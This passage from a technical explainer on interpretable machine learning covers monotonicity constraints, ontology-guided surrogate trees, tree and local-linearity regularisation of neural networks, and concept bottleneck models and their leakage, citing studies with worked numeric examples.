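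Newer networks also use ReLU's mirror image, min(0, z), which rises and then stays flat. In a 2023 design by Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises, only the first layer has to distinguish between constrained and unconstrained features, and the method adds no trainable parameters. Sartor and colleagues prove that alternating the two activations is enough for a four-layer network to approximate any monotone function. Their own layer computes:

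output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

Here σ is the activation, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises or stays the same. The weights can therefore have either sign, which makes the network easier to train.

Lattice networks instead interpolate between values stored in a lattice, which is a table with one value for each point of a grid. The model is monotone in a feature if the values never fall from one grid point to the next in that feature's direction, a condition that can be written as simple inequalities. But even a grid with only two points per feature needs 2ⁿ values for n features, or more than a million for 20 features, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

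Sartor and colleagues compared monotone models on five datasets, and their own model matched or beat all the others. A plain network with non-negative weights and S-shaped activations came within 0.2 percentage points of it on reoffending and loan defaults. But on car fuel consumption, the plain network's squared error was 10.3, against 7.3 for their model, so the better design matters much more for some problems than for others. The comparison doesn't include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't measure how much requiring monotonicity worsens predictions.

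### A guarantee for every input, or good behaviour where someone checked

All of these training methods guarantee the direction for every possible input. A *soft* penalty is easier to add to an existing network. It charges for slopes of the wrong sign at a sample of points:

objective = average error + λ × average of max(0, −slope of f in xᵢ)

A slope of 0.3 contributes nothing to the average, and a slope of −0.2 contributes 0.2, before the average is multiplied by λ. The network keeps its full flexibility, but training checks the slope only at the sampled points. If nobody in the data missed more than six payments, the predicted risk could fall at nine missed payments while the penalty stayed at zero. Even at the sampled points, training can leave a slope negative if that lowers the error enough.

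Testing thousands of random pairs of applicants can't prove that a model has no violations. Certified monotonic networks, a method from 2020, provide that proof by solving an integer program, the kind of problem SLIM solves to find its points. Sartor and colleagues warn that such proofs can take too much computation to be practical. A lender who promises applicants that a missed payment never helps needs a hard constraint or a proof. A soft constraint makes more sense when strong evidence should be able to overturn the expected direction.

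### Whether experts accept monotone models more readily

In a classic study, *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained a rule learner to screen people for early dementia from their age, sex, education and answers to two standard memory tests. Some of its rules made no sense to a neurologist, such as one that classified people over 86 as normal if they needed *more* than two attempts to repeat an address.

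Pazzani and colleagues explain how such rules arise. A rule learner adds conditions one at a time and tests each new one only on the people who satisfy the earlier ones, so the last conditions rest on few people and may reflect chance. Several conditions are also often about equally informative, and nothing in the program favors the one a doctor would expect. To prevent such rules, they deleted every condition whose effect ran opposite to the expected direction before the program could evaluate it.

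Over 50 random divisions of the data, the rules were 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% without them. Without constraints, an average list had 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. Two neurologists then rated 16 lists of each kind, without being told which was which, on how willing they would be to follow them, from 0 to 10:

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
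|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist had worked on the project and knew its purpose, so the second neurologist's opinion is better evidence. The second clearly preferred the monotone rules but was still unwilling to use them, perhaps partly because a monotone rule can be a poor one. One constrained list in Pazzani and colleagues' paper classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever mistakes they make in the tests.

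The ratings were related more closely to the number of violations than to the number of conditions, which suggests that size alone is not an adequate measure of readability. But all the lists were short, so length had little chance to matter. The same researchers added a second medical problem in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). Again the constrained rules were at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

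Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used a much less readable model, XGBoost, to predict whether men would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They surveyed five clinicians about the direction of each effect and identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which higher values should never raise the predicted chance of survival. An unconstrained model broke this rule for tumour stage and other key features, even after training on 68,345 patients.

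Six clinicians then compared constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients. For each patient, a clinician chose the better of two charts, each showing the five features that most influenced one model's prediction. Each additional unit of difference between the two models' explanations raised the odds of choosing the constrained model by about a third (p = 0.031). This shows that clinicians can notice the constraint when it substantially changes a prediction's explanation, but not that they understood either model better. The evidence is also limited because only one clinician judged each patient.

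### What the constraint does to accuracy

Vallon and colleagues' models had the same AUC, 0.77, with and without the constraints. But when trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained models were more accurate, because the clinicians' knowledge partly made up for the small amount of data.

Koklev's benchmark covers five public credit datasets and three boosting libraries. On the two largest datasets, with 105,000 and 829,347 training examples, the constraints lowered the AUC by at most 0.2% of its value. The largest loss was 2.9%, on data about Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 financial ratios and had only 7,352 companies to train on.

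The AUC understates the damage in that case. Fewer than 5% of the companies went bankrupt, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well the model finds those companies, fell by 14% to 16%. The squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%. A bank that sets interest rates from these probabilities would care more about that error than about how well the model ranks companies by risk.

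Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for instance, could only raise the predicted risk. On three of the datasets, the AUC loss was at least seven times as large as with the correct constraints, reaching 21.2% on one. On the smallest dataset, which covers 1,000 German borrowers, the loss was 2.5%, but with so few people that could be chance. On the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced AUC only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly correct ones. Koklev attributes this to the structure of the features, but also suggests rechecking any constraint that reduces AUC about as much as its reverse does. By that standard, some of the 41 directions may be wrong.

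### When the expected direction is wrong

No amount of data can override a hard constraint, as Pazzani and colleagues acknowledge. They planned a softer version that would allow a violation if no acceptable condition were informative enough. Without such an exception, a constraint based on a false belief produces a model that looks sensible to everyone who shares the belief.

If Caruana's team had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk in their pneumonia model, the model would have looked medically correct. The problem with the data would have remained, but nobody would have seen the negative weight that exposed it.

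People can also misjudge the direction of an effect because they don't hold the other features fixed, as a monotone constraint does. A haulier would say that trucks with a higher empty weight carry more cargo, and in the earlier example of four trucks they do. But among trucks with the same loaded weight, those with a higher empty weight carry less. If an analyst forbids a negative coefficient on empty weight, the best linear model ignores that feature and predicts cargo = 0.6 × loaded weight − 1.4. Its predictions for trucks B and C are each wrong by a tonne, whereas the unconstrained formula was exact. Vallon and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking clinicians about the effect of each feature "assuming other features remain fixed".

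The best protection against a wrong constraint is to fit the model without constraints first and look at its curves. A *partial dependence plot* shows how the average prediction changes with one feature, and *individual conditional expectation* curves show how the prediction changes for each person. Both are needed because the average can hide opposite effects. If the risk rises by ten points for 60% of people and falls by five for the other 40%, the average still rises by four. Koklev recommends leaving a feature such as age unconstrained unless these plots support a single direction, because its effect on default is often U-shaped. The plots can mislead when features are correlated, since they may include combinations of values that never occur.

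If a curve does reverse direction, the next step is to check whether the reversal is more than noise. Refitting the model on random resamples gives a rough answer, and *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) develops a formal test. *Analyzing Deviations from Monotonic Trends through Database Repair* (2025) instead measures how much of the data someone would have to change for the expected trend to appear. If removing a handful of records is enough, those records are worth checking for errors. If the reversal remains after these checks, an expert should review it before anyone constrains the model to remove it. With small datasets, the tests may miss a real reversal, and the justification for the constraint then depends almost entirely on the expert's judgment.

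### Steering a model towards familiar terms

A model's effects can all run in the expected direction while its terms mean little to readers. An ontology, or formal vocabulary of the field, can help. An ontology for loans might state that a loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan, that male and female are kinds of gender, and that gender is a kind of quality. A program can use these statements to work out which terms are general and which are specific.

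Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, use this to choose the questions in a decision tree. They start from Trepan, a 1990s algorithm that builds a surrogate tree for a neural network. Trepan uses the network to label the training examples, and generates extra ones so that splits deep in the tree don't depend on too few cases. It scores each split by its *information gain*, or how much it reduces the mixture of classes.

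Their version, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies this gain by a measure of how general the feature is:

adjusted gain = information gain × log(concepts under the feature) / log(all concepts in the ontology)

Their small loan ontology has 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" counts as two, itself and an empty concept that the logic places under everything, so its information gain is multiplied by log 2 / log 13, or 0.27. "Gender" counts as four because it also includes male and female, so its factor is 0.54. A split on gender therefore beats a split on loan applicant if its information gain is more than half as large. A feature that isn't in the ontology gets an adjusted gain of zero.

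The weighting assumes that general terms are easier to understand. It also depends on how much detail the ontology happens to include, because listing more subtypes under a feature makes it count as more general.

### The Trepan Reloaded user study

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method with 63 volunteers (students, friends and acquaintances). Each saw trees about either loans or heart disease, some from Trepan and some from Trepan Reloaded, without knowing which method had produced each tree.

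| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Reloaded | Seconds, Trepan | Seconds, Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Say whether a feature can affect the outcome | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Say what would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

The participants also rated the new trees as easier to understand. These trees were slightly simpler on average, but in the first two tasks the advantage remained after the analysis adjusted for complexity. Fidelity to the network fell by about one percentage point for heart disease and 0.1 for loans. Accuracy on the true outcomes fell further, from 86.0% to 82.8% for heart disease and from 82.4% to 80.9% for loans, which would matter to anyone who used the tree itself to make decisions.

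In one of the loan trees, Trepan Reloaded put gender at the top and left out credit history and education because the ontology had no concepts for them. If the network relies on credit history, a tree that omits it gives applicants a clear but misleading account of their rejection. The remedy is to check before training that the ontology covers every feature experts consider important.

The study tests whether a different choice of terms makes a tree easier for laypeople to use. A cardiologist may well prefer the specific terms that the method avoids. Because Trepan Reloaded extracts its tree from a network, the results don't show how well an ontology would work in a white-box learner trained on the true outcomes. Such a learner could use the same weighting, since Confalonieri and colleagues point out that it also works with other split scores, such as CART's Gini index. They also describe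 a tree learner that uses an ontology to learn rules from data at several levels of abstraction, so it could split on "heart disease" in one place and "angina" in another. Its published results are only preliminary.

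## Train a neural network that a small tree or a linear model can describe

Trepan and Trepan Reloaded extract a tree from a trained network. That training didn't encourage the network to behave like a tree, so a small tree may match it badly. The methods in this section change the training objective so that a simple description fits the network better. The network still makes the predictions, and its weights remain unreadable.

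Burkart and Huber extend "interpretable by design" to such methods, which makes some sense because the penalty strength λ controls how simple the description is. But the trained network isn't a white box, and their survey classes all surrogates as post-hoc. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), who propose one of these methods in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, describe their aim as optimising networks "towards post-hoc decision tree extraction". Calling the model interpretable by design may lead a patient to assume that the printed tree made the decision.

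### How tree regularisation works

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced tree regularisation, which penalises a network according to the size of the tree needed to imitate it:

objective = error + λ × average path length of the imitating tree

Training repeats these steps:

1. **Fit a tree.** Run the network with its current weights on the training inputs, round its predictions to yes or no, fit a decision tree to those answers and prune it.
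2. **Measure the tree.** Calculate its average path length over the training examples.
3. **Train an estimator.** Train a second, much smaller network to estimate this length directly from the first network's weights.
4. **Adjust the weights.** Move the first network's weights in the direction that lowers the error plus λ times the estimate.

Training needs the estimator because the tree's path length has no useful gradient. The path length stays the same under most tiny changes to the weights, as a count of non-zero coefficients does, and jumps when one of the network's yes-or-no answers flips. The estimator's output changes smoothly, so training can use its gradient.

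Estimating a tree's size from a list of weights is difficult. The largest network for one of the medical problems had 41,400 weights, and the estimator typically had about 100 training examples, each pairing a full set of weights with the path length of its tree. Wu and colleagues added examples from random weights and from training runs without the penalty. They also discarded old examples, since the estimator only has to be accurate near the current weights.

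They chose average path length over the total number of nodes to avoid penalising a tree that gives most people a short path but needs a few long branches for unusual cases.

### Sepsis, HIV and speech

Wu and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. The first dataset contained hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the network predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the use of a ventilator. The second covered 53,236 people with HIV and 15 treatment outcomes. The third contained recordings of 630 English speakers, in which the network had to detect sounds such as "b" and "g" that stop the flow of air.

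The results for ventilation show how the penalty works as a control. The path lengths are totals for five trees, one per outcome:

| Penalty strength λ | AUC for ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 94 |
| 70 | 0.881 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 0.834 | 48 |
| 5,000 | 0.675 | 26 |
| 8,000 | 0.503 | 13 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without reducing accuracy. Halving them lowered the AUC by over four points, and shortening them further soon pushed it toward 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

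Tree regularisation gave a higher AUC than penalties on the size of the weights, such as L1, at the same average path length. The difference was 0.05 to 0.1 for sepsis trees with average paths of 2 to 10 questions, and 0.03 to 0.15 for one of the HIV outcomes, a low count of immune cells, at path lengths of 10 to 15.

Comparison with transparent models is a harder test. For ventilation, plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.824, and the trees that imitated it had a total path length of 32. The penalised network's AUC was only slightly higher at a path length of 48 and much lower at 26. An ordinary decision tree had an AUC of 0.851 with a total path length of 76. For death in hospital, the network at λ = 2,000 had an AUC of 0.723, higher than logistic regression (0.698) and the tree (0.702). The method can therefore be worth using for some outcomes, but identifying them requires a comparison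 with simple models.

These comparisons also measure accuracy (AUC) on the network but simplicity (path length) on the tree. A doctor who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's accuracy, which may be lower. The network and the tree gave the same answer for 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome.

A sepsis specialist looked at the trees for λ = 2,000. The ventilation tree made sense to him because it used measurements of breathing, such as respiratory rate and blood oxygen. The tree for death in hospital did not make sense to him, because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But death in hospital was also the outcome with the lowest fidelity (81%, measured on a smaller network). The odd branches may therefore be errors in the tree that don't match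 the network's predictions, so it would help to check what the network predicts for those patients before investigating further.

Wu and colleagues also used a penalised network to correct the errors of a more readable model, a hidden Markov model, which assigns each hour to one of a limited number of states. For ventilation, this combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, whereas a network alone needed 60. But the path length covers only the network, so a reader also has to understand the states.

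### A separate tree for each group of patients

A small tree that matches the network everywhere may not exist. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) concede that they had been "fortunate" in their earlier experiments. They propose fitting one tree to each of several input regions defined by experts, such as surgical patients and other patients.

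Penalising the sum of the average path lengths over all regions can make one region's tree too simple. Suppose the average path is two questions for surgical patients and six for the others. Cutting the surgical tree from two questions to none lowers the sum by two, as does cutting the other tree from six to four. The first option may reduce overall accuracy less, especially if there are few surgical patients, but it gives all of them the same prediction. Penalising only the longest average path removes the incentive to cut the surgical tree, because the penalty then falls only if the six-question tree gets shorter.

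Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) found in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that this version needed about nine times as many passes through the data. Two regions would take turns, one growing more complex while the penalty simplified the other. Spreading the penalty over the few most complex regions solved the problem. In an artificial example with five regions, the resulting network was 93% accurate, with an average path length of 8.2. A network trained with a single global tree was 85% accurate, with an average path length of 6.3, and one trained without a penalty was 83% accurate, with an average path length of 17.9.

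The same paper reports that the original estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended with different networks. *Beyond Sparsity* had reported more consistent results on artificial data, where seven of ten runs with a strong penalty produced trees with exactly the same structure. Wu and colleagues made the estimates more reliable by mixing earlier sets of weights to create more training examples, and by fixing the random choices in the tree software so that the same predictions always gave the same tree. Each change cut the estimator's average squared error by more than three-quarters.

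Fidelity averaged 89% over six datasets, so the regional trees still sometimes disagreed with the network. An HIV specialist preferred a regional tree taken from the network to a tree trained directly on the same patients, because the regional tree's splits captured more of the virus's genetics. This is the best argument for the approach, since it suggests that the network can lead to a better tree than the data alone. However, the evidence is one specialist's opinion of one pair of trees.

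### A faster penalty on the weights

Schaaf and colleagues avoid the trees and the estimator during training. Their penalty uses only the network's weights:

penalty = λ₁ × Σ|weights| + λ₂ × Σ|WᵀW − I|

The first term is the L1 penalty. In the second, each column of the matrix W holds the incoming weights of one unit, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when every unit's weight vector has length one and is at right angles to that of every other unit in the layer.

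The reason for combining them is geometric. A unit that gives weight to both age and blood pressure draws a slanted boundary between patients, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of small cuts. If all its weight is on age, the boundary is a simple age cut-off, like a split in a tree. L1 encourages this, but it would be just as satisfied if every unit used age. The second term makes the units use different features. For two units and two features, the terms before multiplication by λ₁ and λ₂ are:

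| Weights of the two units | L1 term | Orthogonality term |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 1.92 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Only the last pair does well on both. The argument is clearest for the first layer, whose inputs are the original features. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so an axis-aligned boundary there may not be a cut-off on any single original feature.

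Schaaf and colleagues compared the methods on one artificial and seven real datasets. They got tree regularisation to shorten the paths on only three of the eight, and on those three it took 30 to 70 times as long as their own penalty. Tree regularisation was clearly better on an artificial problem with a curved boundary and only two features. On the real data, their penalty generally gave the best accuracy for a given path length, though on some datasets it was barely better than L1 alone or an ordinary tree.

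Fidelity rose most on the datasets where it had been lowest. For hospital readmissions of people with diabetes, it rose from 81% without a penalty to 92% with one. For the mushroom data, where the task is to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, it was 98% with or without the penalty.

The mushroom data also produced a tree with a single question, whether the mushroom has an odour. Schaaf and colleagues considered it less informative than a tree with an average path of about six questions, which showed how several features combine. They also trained ten networks from different random starting weights and checked how often all ten trees agreed. Simpler trees were not more reproducible on data about survivors of the *Titanic*, where all ten agreed 100% of the time with weak penalties but 70% of the time with a strong one.

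### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose a network flags 50 of 1,000 patients as likely to die. A tree with a single leaf that labels everyone a survivor agrees with the network on 95% of patients. Its path length is zero, so it also counts as perfectly simple, yet it explains none of the warnings. Another tree might flag 40 of the same 50 patients plus 40 others. It also disagrees with the network on 50 patients, so its fidelity is 95% too, but it is far more informative about whom the network flags. Fidelity should therefore be reported separately for the flagged patients, where it is 0% for the first tree and 80% for the second.

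Wu and colleagues reply that perfect agreement would be undesirable, because the network should do better than a small tree on difficult cases. This is a fair defence of the network's accuracy, since the hospital could use the tree alone if the two always agreed. But the difficult cases, where they disagree, are often the ones a doctor most wants explained.

A hospital can at least detect this by running both models on every patient, and it can withhold the tree's explanation when they disagree. But agreement on the answer doesn't prove that the tree is faithful to the network's computation. If high blood pressure and old age usually occur together, the tree may split on one while the network relies on the other.

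### Making a network almost linear around each input

Some explanations describe a network's behaviour only near one input. LIME, a popular program, makes small changes to the input, records the network's predictions and fits a linear model to them. A loan applicant could then see from the linear model how much a higher income would help. If the network's predictions vary erratically near the input, no linear model will fit them well.

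Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, therefore train the network to be easy to describe in this way. Their method, ExpO, has two versions. For each training input x, it samples m nearby points x′ and computes one of these penalties:

- **Fidelity penalty:** (1/m) × Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))², where f is the network and g is the linear model that best fits its predictions at the sampled points.
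- **Stability penalty:** (1/m) × Σ (f(x′) − f(x))², which charges for any change in the prediction. They use it for images, where a linear formula in single pixels would mean little.

Unlike a tree, a linear model fitted by least squares changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training can follow the gradient of the penalty. The fidelity penalty needs more sampled points as the number of features grows, because a linear model with many features can fit a few points perfectly. A version that takes less computation changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

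A small example shows what the penalties reward. Three networks each value a house at $200,000, and the table gives their valuations, in thousands of dollars, when only the floor area changes:

| Network | −20 m² | −10 m² | Same | +10 m² | +20 m² | Fidelity penalty | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggly | 196 | 203 | 200 | 197 | 204 | 8 | 10 |
| Gentle | 198 | 199 | 200 | 201 | 202 | 0 | 2 |
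| Steep | 194 | 197 | 200 | 203 | 206 | 0 | 18 |

The best line through the wiggly network's valuations rises by $1,000 for every 10 m², the same as the gentle network's. An owner who relied on that line and added 10 m² would see the valuation fall by $3,000. The fidelity penalty increases with this mismatch. It is zero for the steep network, because a line describes that network perfectly, but the stability penalty is largest for the steep network.

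The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the samples reach only 10 m² in each direction, the wiggly network's valuations are 203, 200 and 197. These lie exactly on a line, so the fidelity penalty is zero, but in the explanation extra space now *lowers* the price. Each explanation accurately summarises its own range, but an owner who sees only the slope can't tell which range it covers.

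Plumb and colleagues rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and sampled from a normal distribution around each input. They used a standard deviation of 0.5 for training but 0.1 for measuring the explanations, because the wider neighbourhood gave slightly better results on housing data. They also tested MAPLE, an explanation program that learns its neighbourhoods from the data. Its explanations generally improved too, which suggests the benefit isn't limited to the exact neighbourhood used in training.

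### Better explanations at little cost in accuracy

On seven regression datasets, the fidelity penalty often reduced the explanations' errors by more than half. These are results on test data, with LIME as the explainer and targets rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 (lower is better throughout):

| Dataset | Explanation error, ordinary | Explanation error, ExpO | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO |
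|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Red wine quality | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Song release year | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.583 | 0.557 |

In predicting hospital deaths, the penalty reduced the explanation error from 0.18 to 0.05, and accuracy was 83.4% with the penalty and 83.0% without it. The version that needs less computation reduced accuracy to 82.0%.

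Predictions stayed accurate partly because Plumb and colleagues tried six penalty strengths and kept the one that gave the lowest prediction error on validation data, just as an analyst might tune the Lasso for accuracy. When they deliberately set the penalty too high on breast cancer data, the explanations became much more accurate, but the predictions became less accurate.

On images of handwritten digits, the stability penalty reduced how much a map of the influential pixels changes when the image changes slightly. This measure fell from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy was 99% with and without the penalty. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the maps come from the network's gradients. If a network's output is ten times flatter, the measure is a hundred times lower, even if the pattern in the maps is no steadier.

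### The house price task

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether better scores help people. They recruited 60 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to raise a predicted house price into a target range. Each participant saw an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side, both starting from the same house. A list beside each network showed LIME's estimate of how much each feature would change the price. Participants pressed a button to change one feature by a fixed amount, saw the new price and a new explanation, and continued until they reached the target. The features had labels such as "Item 7" instead of names, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about houses.

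Each person played five rounds. Plumb and colleagues removed six participants who had a round among the longest 1%, assuming they were clicking at random. Some of those rounds ran to hundreds of steps. The other 54 participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary network and 15 had no preference. When asked which network's prices changed as they expected, 26 chose ExpO and 11 chose the ordinary network.

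This is good evidence that the explanations became better guides to what the network does next. A simple program that chose features using only the explanations also finished sooner with the ExpO network. The study hid the feature names, so it doesn't show that anybody understood the network as a whole or could have spotted a mistake in it. Some participants who preferred the ordinary network seem to have benefited from its bad explanations, because an unexpected jump in its prediction sometimes landed in the target range.

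### Whether the penalty only makes the network smoother

In a workshop version of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) illustrate ExpO with a credit-rating network and describe the penalised network as "much smoother and therefore easier to explain". If ExpO only makes networks smoother, a standard smoothing technique might work as well.

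In the full paper's more careful account, the fidelity penalty smooths only the part of the network that a line can't explain. The steep network in the house example shows the difference. Plumb and colleagues also tried L1 and L2 penalties on the weights, which can make a network smoother, but neither significantly affected the explanations.

A more serious worry is that the penalty makes the whole network nearly linear. Plumb and colleagues print explanations for five red wines. The coefficient for sulphates ranges from 0.13 to 0.38 in the ordinary network but only from 0.16 to 0.18 in the ExpO network, where the coefficient for alcohol is 0.30 for all five wines. If the local explanations are almost the same everywhere, one linear model may describe the entire network, and an analyst should check whether ordinary linear regression predicts equally well. On another dataset, where the true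 relationship is almost linear, the penalty cut the prediction error by a factor of 500, which suggests that it was pushing the network towards a linear function.

Anyone who trains a network this way must first decide what kind of description its readers will use. A network that behaves like a small tree changes its prediction abruptly at each cut-off, and a linear model fits these jumps badly. Plumb and colleagues accordingly found that small decision trees are difficult to explain with LIME, although a person can read the trees directly.

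## Make a network predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps, written f(g(x)). With knee x-rays, g might estimate whether the image x shows bone spurs and other named findings, and f would grade the arthritis from those estimates alone. The readable part is therefore a step in the prediction, unlike a surrogate tree, which is separate from the network that makes the predictions and can give different answers. But g is usually still a black box, so a doctor can see which findings led to the grade but not what in the image led to the findings.

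### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose f is a linear formula that grades severity from 0 to 4 using three concepts, each with a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present):

severity = 0.2 + 1.0 × bone spurs + 1.8 × narrowed joint + 0.6 × hardened bone

A radiologist looks at one patient's x-ray and sees that the joint is clearly narrowed, although the network gave that concept only 0.2. She changes the value to 1:

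| | Network's value | Adds | Corrected value | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0.20 | | 0.20 |
| Bone spurs | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Narrowed joint | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Hardened bone | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| **Severity** | | **1.76** | | **3.20** |

The grade rises by 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*. Here f uses the corrected value, whereas editing a surrogate tree would not change the network's prediction.

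### Training the two parts together or separately

Training needs examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. In *joint* training, the algorithm adjusts both parts at once to minimise:

objective = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss measures how far the concept values are from their labels. Suppose one network has a prediction loss of 0.20 and a concept loss of 0.30, and another has 0.25 and 0.10. The first network has the lower total loss if λ is below 0.25, and the second does if λ is above it. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect on training, so the result is an ordinary network.

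The alternative is to train g and f separately. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concept labels while f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. But f is then used on g's predictions, which contain errors that f wasn't trained on. In *sequential* training, g is trained first and f learns from g's predictions, so f can give less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. Neither method uses errors in the final prediction to train g. Joint training does, which can improve accuracy but can also shift g's outputs away from the concepts they are supposed to represent.

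Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced this framework in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays and on identifying bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they estimated the concepts more accurately than linear probes fitted to an ordinary network after training. Correcting the bottleneck models' concept mistakes significantly improved their final predictions.

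The bird result is weaker evidence of readable reasoning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that every training photo of a species has the same concept labels. A network could therefore get all 112 attributes right by recognising the species first and then listing its attributes, rather than using the attributes to identify the species. The same paper used λ = 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, and warns that results depend heavily on this choice.

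### When a concept value carries more than its name

Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and "red wings" is the only concept. The labels can't separate the species. But if the network gives the concept 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other, f can separate them with a cut-off at 0.9. Both values round to "yes", so the concept looks 100% accurate. This is *leakage*, where a concept's value carries information that its label doesn't.

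Leakage can also make correct interventions reduce accuracy. If an expert confirms that the wings are red and sets the value to 1 in both cases, f assigns every bird to the first species. With equal numbers of each species, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes between a concept value that reveals too much about the answer, as here, and one that reveals too much about another concept. Neither lowers accuracy, so researchers have to look for leakage deliberately:

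- **Remove concepts.** *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reasons that accuracy should drop significantly when f gets fewer concepts. A sharper version keeps only concepts that are irrelevant to the task.
- **Compare with the true labels.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the network's values. If the network's values predict the answer better than the truth does, they contain something extra.
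- **Enter the true concepts.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces all the network's concept values with correct ones. Accuracy falls if the network was relying on anything else.
- **Shuffle the labels.** The same paper retrains the network with each image's concept labels swapped for another image's. These labels say nothing about the image, so accuracy well above chance means that the answer is getting through some other way.

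In the last two tests, the paper found no leakage in its own model but strong leakage in LF-CBM, an earlier design whose output layer reads class information from continuous concept values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a leakage measure based on information theory, tested it mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

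A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* scored four designs on how much their concepts reveal about the answer. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002, but ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

### Letting other information past the bottleneck

The choice of concepts limits how accurate a bottleneck without leakage can be. If two species share all 112 attributes, f makes the same prediction for both. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy of giving f additional information z from the input, so that the prediction becomes f(c, z). This *side channel* recovers accuracy, but the named concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

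The unexplained part can also interfere with the explained part. Suppose a side channel adds 0.7 to the knee patient's severity because it detected the narrowed joint that the concept layer missed. When the radiologist corrects the concept, the model counts the narrowing twice and gives 3.9 instead of 3.2. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from its side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels as a direct route for leakage.

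### Thirty-three thousand labels for a language model

A language model that predicts through named concepts needs concepts for almost everything people write about. Guide Labs built a vocabulary of such concepts, called Atlas, for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model it released in February 2026. The company made the labels, the model and the tests, so the results in its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, are its own measurements.

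Unlike the ontologies that steer a decision tree towards familiar terms, Atlas comes mostly from language models:

1. **Tag.** A language model wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each of 44 million passages, such as "video-games" or "fishing-techniques". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. **Group.** Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent. The language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates.
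3. **Label.** A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

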